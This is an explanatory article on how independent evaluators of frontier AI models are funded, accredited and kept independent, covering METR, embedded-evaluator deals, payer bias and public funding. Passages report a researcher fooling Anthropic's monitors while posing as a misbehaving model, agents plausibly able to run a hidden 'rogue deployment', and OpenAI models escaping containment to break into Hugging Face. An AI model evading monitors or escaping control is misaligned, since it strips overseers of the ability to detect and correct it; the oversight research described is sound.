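# Funding and licensing independent evaluators of frontier AI models

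## Who evaluates frontier AI models today, and who pays them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The companies that build and release these models, called developers, run their own safety tests. Outside organisations, usually called evaluators, increasingly test the same models or review the developers' claims about them.

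Nobody has settled how evaluators should be paid or who should decide whether they are qualified. The company being assessed can hire and pay its own evaluator (developer-pays). A government can pay through grants, contracts or its own testing body (public funding). Several payers can also contribute to one fund that pays evaluators, so that no single developer does (pooled funding).

Registration, accreditation and licensing differ in how much they demand of an evaluator. Registration puts an evaluator on a public list after it discloses certain facts about itself, with little or no test of competence. Accreditation means that a recognised body has found the evaluator competent under a published standard. A licence is permission from a public authority, which can withdraw it, and an organisation may not do the job without one. Much of the field still works without any of these. Around the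 start of October 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law required developers to use an outside evaluator, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

### From access agreement to report

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, or a judgement of the risk it poses. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure ability in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things the model wasn't asked to do, and still others cover the developer's safety procedures. The results can change what the developer does next. For example, a company that learns its model is very good at biology might make it decline certain requests from the general public, or hold back the release.

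Outside evaluators need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, because it runs on the developer's own systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes the pilot behind the report, which involved negotiated agreements, technical access to each company's models, a review of non-public information and a private report for each participant.

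According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff tested the models with six benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. They also collected information from the companies on their internal use of AI agents and on undisclosed incidents. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model to test whether the company's monitoring software would detect the behavior. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very hard.

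The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments. A reader commenting on that post said that METR acknowledged in a footnote that any company could have left the process silently at any time.

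An evaluator that sees unreleased products also has to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

Some evaluators have only days to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four, NPR found. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.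 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to bargaining power, which in his view lies entirely with the companies.

An audit differs from an evaluation in that it checks a developer's conduct and claims against a stated standard, though it may include an evaluation. An evaluator might find that a model can write working attack software. An auditor would also check whether the developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own safety policy when the results came in. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits and work on standards for them, but not to conduct them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed. Level 1 is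 third-party testing with limited access, roughly what developers commission now. Level 4 would give assurance strong enough to support an international treaty. Some current work falls between testing and auditing. For example, METR has reviewed Anthropic's written risk reports, judging the company's reasoning as well as its models, but without an agreed standard.

### Non-profits, companies and government bodies

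METR, the best-documented of the non-profits, is funded mainly by donations. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, along with funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which pool money from donors rather than developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. In *Featured Research*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments.

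METR discloses one large exception to the rule, which is that developers give it "significant free tokens", or free use of their models, for evaluations and its other research. METR has written in a report that this and its need for access to non-public models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

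METR's donation policy seems to have tightened over time. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising post, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that the organisation was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She also wrote that METR needs money to compete with developers' pay, because it recruits people who could otherwise work for them. It needs these people to understand safety arguments that depend on fine details of how a developer trained its model.

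METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments from donors over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures are not directly comparable because commitments are promises of money that may cover several years, but the growth is steep even if we allow generously for that. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

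Apollo Research and Transluce are also small specialists, most of which are non-profits. Apollo studies whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit, examines what is missing from developers' own tests, among other things. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Other organisations do related work with philanthropic funding. One is Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose general grant in April 2025 was $8.5 million. Founders Pledge describes much smaller grants, $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, for evaluating whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI is developing its tests for a consortium of the European AI Office, which, according to the charity, lacks the capacity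 to enforce the safety standards itself. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. Unlike METR, it takes donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, as Kahn reported.

Some evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Unlike METR's donors, investors in such a company expect it to find paying customers. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities. The largest of these businesses is Accenture, a consulting group whose specialist AI business, Faculty, began an evaluation partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic pays for that work, which makes the partnership the clearest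 case that autumn of a developer paying its evaluator.

The other evaluators are government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and does research for the British government. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer that dislikes their findings cannot cut their income, though it could still refuse them access where access is voluntary. METR, one of the most prominent private evaluators, names UK AISI among its donors, so it too is partly publicly funded.

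Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. More funding alone would not expand it quickly, because few people have the necessary expertise and no ties to the developers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, expected that qualified evaluators would usually have crossed paths with developers' staff during their careers.

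### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The question of who pays evaluators became urgent in the autumn of 2026, when the largest developers promised outsiders far more access than before. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI software. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on the incident, and METR took no payment, CNBC reported. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day and spoke of "employee-like access".

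An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) explained that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. This takes much more labour than a week of outside testing. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. It said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR, by contrast, would use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks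 Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Both choices drew objections. NPR reported that Accenture already had another business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to corporate customers, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: no ownership or governance by a frontier AI company, no other significant commercial business with one, and no payment or reward that depends on the findings. Accenture's arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the second condition. A flat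 fee from the developer would satisfy the third, so the minimum conditions do not rule out developers paying their evaluators.

On 29 September President Trump presented a one-page accord to technology executives at the White House. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They voluntarily agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC noted that it was still undecided how the evaluators should be funded, how much access they should have and to whom they should report. Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

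The companies have since moved furthest on access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms for METR. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture, which is withheld because the same evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it may say so publicly without revealing what they cover.

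OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. It sets out protocols on scope, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but has no heading for payment. Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether the model does what its makers intend) and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's role is therefore closer to a technical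 consultant's than to an outside judge's.

Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed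 that the programme did not give assessors employee-level access.

These are private contracts, and their terms vary by company. The companies have agreed even less on funding. In December 2026, the known arrangements were the same as in September, with Anthropic paying Accenture and METR covering its own costs. Lawmakers have begun to address evaluators' qualifications. In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give government-approved private assessors a role, and in September California enacted two laws.

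### Who should pay, who should qualify, and Anthropic's answer

This leaves open who should pay evaluators and who should decide which organisations qualify. Anthropic (2026), itself a developer, gives one of the fuller answers to both questions in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, three months before the pledges. The framework makes recommendations mainly to the US federal government. Half of it covers how society can prepare for biological and cyber attacks, and the other half sets out duties for developers.

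Those duties would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would have to test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also have to publish a safety framework, a report with each major new model, and a general risk report every six months, and report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

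The developer would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic defines "independent" as having no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among the individual reviewers. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish its own review, stating whether it disagrees with the developer's key claims and whether the redactions were justified. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

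Anthropic accepts that too few organisations could independently evaluate frontier models today. It asks government to publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, support new entrants, and provide public money or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives governments and industry joint responsibility for building up the field. Evaluators would certify their independence and make disclosures about pay, shareholdings, board seats and employment. To discourage evaluator shopping, in which developers choose the evaluator likely to be most lenient, agencies could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random. Eventually, a government body might work alongside private evaluators or replace them.

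The licensing proposal is more tentative than the rest. Under one option in the framework, if an evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, an agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already deployed. The framework proposes four ways to judge whether an evaluator is suitable, without a preference among them: licensing, published qualification standards, a rating system and a case-by-case review of the evaluator's credentials.

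Anthropic would be one of the companies regulated under its own framework, which matters when judging the proposals. Some run against its immediate interest, especially the power to block its products. The size thresholds would exempt small developers, which also weakens the common suspicion that a large firm wants rules in order to burden small rivals. However, the default arrangement for evaluators suits developers, because each would hire its own evaluator from the start, while ratings, random assignment, licensing and pooled funding would be optional for governments. Three months after publishing the framework, Anthropic hired Accenture on the developer-pays terms it had asked governments to help replace.

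## How payment by the developer can bias an evaluation

An evaluator paid by a developer may lose that customer by publishing bad news about it. The evaluator can avoid this without lying, by choosing easier tests, stopping its search sooner or describing a worrying result in milder words. Its staff may do these things without quite noticing. How tempting this is depends on how much the evaluator would lose by reporting honestly, compared with what it would lose if it were caught.

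### A simple model of the incentive

The following inequality is a simplification made for this reference. An evaluator gains nothing by softening a finding when

*q* × *F* < *d* × *L*

where:

- *q* is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report
- *F* is the value of that client's future work
- *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report
- *L* is the evaluator's loss if that happens, including fines, other clients and its good name

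Suppose a developer's future work is worth $10 million to an evaluator, and a bad report adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator an expected $4 million (0.4 × $10 million). If a false clean report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million, the expected cost of that report is $2 million. The evaluator therefore expects to lose less by giving the false report, even though exposure would cost twice as much as the developer's future work is worth.

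Each of the usual remedies changes one term. The table applies them one at a time to the same example, with invented figures.

| Remedy | Change | *q* × *F* | *d* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $4 million | $2 million |
| Pooled funding, or an outside body that assigns the evaluator | *q* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Other income that could replace most of the client's fees | effective *F* falls from $10 million to $4 million | $1.6 million | $2 million |
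| Inspection of the evaluator's work | *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | $4 million | $6 million |
| A licence that an authority can revoke | *L* rises from $20 million to $50 million | $4 million | $5 million |

Any one of these would be enough in the example. However, *d* and *L* are multiplied together, so a heavy penalty achieves little if nobody is likely to discover the false report. If the chance of exposure were 1% instead of 10%, the loss would have to exceed $400 million for an honest report to be more profitable.

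An evaluator that misses a danger in a frontier model may well have little chance of being exposed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. The evaluator could therefore often plausibly say that its tests could not have revealed the danger. Developers' reports on new models also tend to give few details of how evaluators reached their results, which makes the work hard to check.

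The inequality represents an evaluator as a single person who weighs only money. Real evaluators also care about the truth and their colleagues' respect, which makes them more likely to report honestly. But timing weakens the incentive to be honest, because a client can leave within weeks, while a biased report may take years to be exposed, and the people who wrote it may have moved on by then.

The inequality also leaves out evaluator shopping, which can bias published findings even if every evaluator is honest. If three evaluators sincerely disagree about how much evidence of danger should worry us, a developer can read their past reports and hire the least worried of them. The public then sees only the mildest of three possible judgements. If other developers do the same, the lenient evaluator grows and the strict ones struggle to stay in business. Inspections and penalties do little about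 this, since the lenient report is not false. The remedy is to remove, or at least limit, the developer's choice of evaluator.

### Evidence from bond ratings

The best natural experiment on how the source of payment affects an evaluation comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that borrow money by selling bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

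*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period, so its ratings serve as the benchmark. S&P began charging issuers in 1974. Before then, its ratings were lower than Moody's, but afterward they rose until the two no longer differed. If companies' finances had improved, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

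S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. This cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The average effect was modest, but ratings rose only for bonds that gave S&P a greater conflict of interest. Jiang and colleagues, in the version published in 2012, measured this conflict by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. An AI evaluator could similarly have a good record on average and still be unreliable about the few models on which its client has the most at stake.

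The study used another agency's ratings as its benchmark, so it shows that S&P's ratings moved in the direction its new customers wanted, but it cannot by itself show that the earlier ratings were more accurate. It also covers only one change at one agency half a century ago. Bond raters use a letter scale that allows direct comparison across many bonds, whereas evaluators of frontier models publish a small number of reports in different forms. It seems reasonable to expect bias in the same direction in AI evaluations, but we can infer little about its size from the bond study.

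Changing who pays doesn't necessarily remove the bias, since investors have interests of their own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades benefit investors who must hold capital against risky bonds, because they can then buy high-yielding bonds while setting aside less capital. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings shifted with the client's position, although the shift was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

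The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that credit ratings give a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for them than under the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-linked securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but the ratings could still have been inflated, because raising every rating by one category wouldn't change the order. For a frontier model, the absolute level of safety usually matters more than the ranking, because the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, not whether it is safer than another one.

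Writers on AI assessment also cite Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The case illustrates how other business with a client can make *F* much larger than the audit fee. It proves little about auditors in general, because people remember Enron for its collapse, and we'd also need to know how often auditors with similar consulting fees did their jobs properly.

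These studies all concern bonds, and none measures payer bias in AI evaluation. To measure it, researchers would need evaluators with different payers to assess the same model with the same access and scoring rule. Ideally they would assign the evaluators at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Developers currently negotiate different access with each evaluator, so a milder report might result from less time with the model rather than from the developer's fee.

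### When reputation is enough

The main counter-argument is that evaluators have reputations to protect. A developer buys an outside evaluation largely because other people will believe it, so an evaluation from an evaluator known for leniency is worth little. On this view, *L* is much larger than the penalty for one bad report, because it includes all the future work that depends on the evaluator's reputation. In the example above, honesty would be the more profitable choice if *L* were more than $40 million, even with only a 10% chance of exposure.

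This argument works best when mistakes come to light quickly. Investors can compare a bond's rating with whether the bond defaults. But a false clean report on a frontier model may go unnoticed for years if nobody misuses the model, and in the worst case it would take a catastrophe to reveal the error. Andersen had one of the best-known names in accounting, but the prospect of losing its business did not restrain it in time, and it lost that business over Enron.

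The evaluator's customers also have to care whether readers believe the report. A company that wants to reassure sophisticated buyers or insurers will care a great deal, but one that needs a report only to satisfy a legal requirement may prefer the most lenient evaluator the law allows. Similarly, Fazeli interprets the Egan-Jones result as support for the theory that regulations tied to ratings encourage inflated ratings, whoever pays for them.

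An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one, so concern for its reputation should restrain it more than it restrains a start-up with a single large customer. METR depends on donors who value its independence, so it would risk much of its income by appearing to protect a developer. Accenture is harder to judge because it has a large business to lose from a scandal but also much to gain from favoring Anthropic, whose products it earns money by promoting.

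### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that refuses all payment can still need the developer's goodwill. In that case, *F* stands for access, free computing and anything else the developer could withdraw. Under the standard in Anthropic's October announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally (Anthropic). Hardly any evaluator of unreleased models could fully meet the operational part, because they all depend on the developer for access.

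Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an evaluator's dependence on the developer in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, which was due to begin in early December 2026, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI could in principle use the same power to keep out a known critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

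The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose this opportunity if its first report displeases OpenAI. To limit this pressure, Transluce has kept editorial control and will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Transluce still depends on OpenAI, but these terms make it easier for readers to see where that might have affected the report.

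Limited access can weaken findings even if the evaluator resists pressure. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but its account of the AI agents quotes the researchers' own report.

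A developer that controls publication can limit what the public learns, even from an honest evaluator. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Apollo's agreement includes a partial safeguard. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz). Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

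Some evaluators have less freedom than this. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators at the upper two levels, including METR, can publish without approval, but those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A developer with that power could release the reassuring reports and withhold the rest. Each published report might be accurate, but together they could give a false impression, as with evaluator shopping. Withholding reports also lowers *d*, because outsiders cannot check a report they have never seen.

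Equity creates a more direct interest in the developer's success. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined Moody's after it sold shares to the public in 2000. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The gap grew with the size and duration of the investment, and differences between the issuers did not explain it. Moody's owners held these investments, so a rule that covers only an evaluator's own shareholdings would miss the problem.

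Individual staff can have such interests too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators recruit some experts from AI companies, whose former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. They also warn that an assessor might later take a job at a company they have assessed. Waiting periods between jobs can reduce the incentive to please a possible future employer, but they make recruiting harder in a field with few qualified people.

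A developer may also want to buy an evaluator outright. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests some independence, but an offer of that size shows how much an evaluator's owners might gain from staying on good terms with a developer.

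### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on the developer's employees to tell them where to look and what they have missed, and those employees depend on the developer for their jobs. That dependence became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had taken no payment for that work, so a ban on fees would not have prevented the dispute.

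OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and described a breach of trust that went beyond what they had discussed in public. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not disclosed the details.

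Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

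The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had begun looking for the source of a leak after a news site wrote about the design of its Astra model in September. Its security staff suspected the three employees of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. The security staff examined the employees' personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages when talking to him on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to the news site, and the three denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

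Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A developer has good reason to dismiss someone who leaks the design of its models, and Anthropic also withholds such designs from METR. But the dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but their fear would not be surprising.

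In a letter published on 8 October, the three dismissed safety team members said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October, asking OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

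OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four assessors it named on 16 November. But it acknowledged that the first phase would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. We can't attribute the narrower scope to the dismissals, because OpenAI's managers had already argued over how much METR should see. Korbak had also called for clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors, and the November agreements include some. For example, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

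## Government money for evaluators

If a government pays an evaluator, the developer cannot punish an unfavorable report by hiring someone else, so the evaluator has less reason to soften its findings. Public funding would make economic sense even if evaluators never softened a finding, because many people benefit from a published safety finding without paying for it, so hardly anyone has enough reason to buy one.

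### Why private buyers pay for too little evaluation

A published evaluation is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. If an evaluator reports that a new model can break into hospital software, hospitals, insurers and foreign governments can all act on the report, and an extra reader costs nothing.

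An evaluation is worth doing if its total value to everyone exceeds its cost, but an organisation acting alone will buy it only if its own benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose an evaluation costs $3 million and would save each of 20 organisations an expected $500,000. It is worth $10 million in total, but none of them would spend $3 million to save $500,000. They could split the cost at $150,000 each, but each would do better still by letting the other 19 pay.

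An evaluator could instead sell its report privately to subscribers. This would bring in some money, but it would keep the finding from people who could have used it at no extra cost.

The developer is the buyer most likely to gain enough from an evaluation to pay for it alone, because a favorable report helps sell the model. But a finding that delays a release may greatly benefit the public while harming the developer, so we should expect developers to buy too few of the evaluations most likely to find serious problems. They also have little reason to pay for better testing methods that their rivals could use for free.

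This argument shows that private buyers will probably pay for too little evaluation, but not that the government has to make up the difference. Donors such as METR's already cover some of it, and a law could require developers to pay for more evaluation than they would choose to buy.

### Whether taxpayers would be subsidising rich companies

An obvious objection to public funding is that developers create the risk and earn the profits, so they should pay for the tests. A company that can afford Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has little need for taxpayers' money. If a government runs a test that the developer would otherwise have bought, the developer saves money and the public gets no additional evaluation.

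Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies arguably should bear most of the cost of evaluations because they stand to gain the most from advanced models. But they warn that letting the companies also do the evaluations would be risky because the companies have an interest in favourable results.

A government can answer the objection by paying the evaluator itself and recovering the money from developers through a fee or levy. This costs taxpayers little, and the developer cannot withhold the evaluator's pay.

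Some costs also don't belong to any one developer. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose using only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", so that AI companies don't pay for the standards that will govern them. Companies would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use. The objection therefore seems strong for a routine test of one company's product but weak for the standards evaluators apply to every product.

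### Testing bodies, contracts and grants

Public money can reach evaluation by three routes, which differ in who chooses the question and who controls the answer.

A government can set up its own testing body. Politicians set its budget and broad mandate, and its staff choose which models to test, negotiate access with developers and run the tests. The money pays for public employees and computing. The government owns the results and decides what to publish, subject to its agreements with the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues see this as the best way to keep information secure, handle classified evidence and stay independent of companies. It is expensive, however, and does little to help outside evaluators grow.

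To hire an evaluator by contract, a public agency defines a job, such as building tests for whether a model can manipulate people, then invites bids, chooses a contractor and pays for the agreed work. The agency usually controls how the results are used, though the contract can leave some rights with the contractor. The European AI Office works with METR and FAR.AI this way. Contracts give an agency specialist skills that it lacks and let it supervise the work closely. But a contractor tests what the contract specifies, so a danger that the agency didn't think of may go untested.

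Grants give the outside organisation more freedom. It proposes its own project, a panel or agency decides whether to fund it, and the organisation usually keeps and publishes the results. UK AISI's first Challenge Fund offered £5 million for research on AI security and safety, up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Such grants suit a research project better than a permanent team that must be ready whenever a developer finishes a model.

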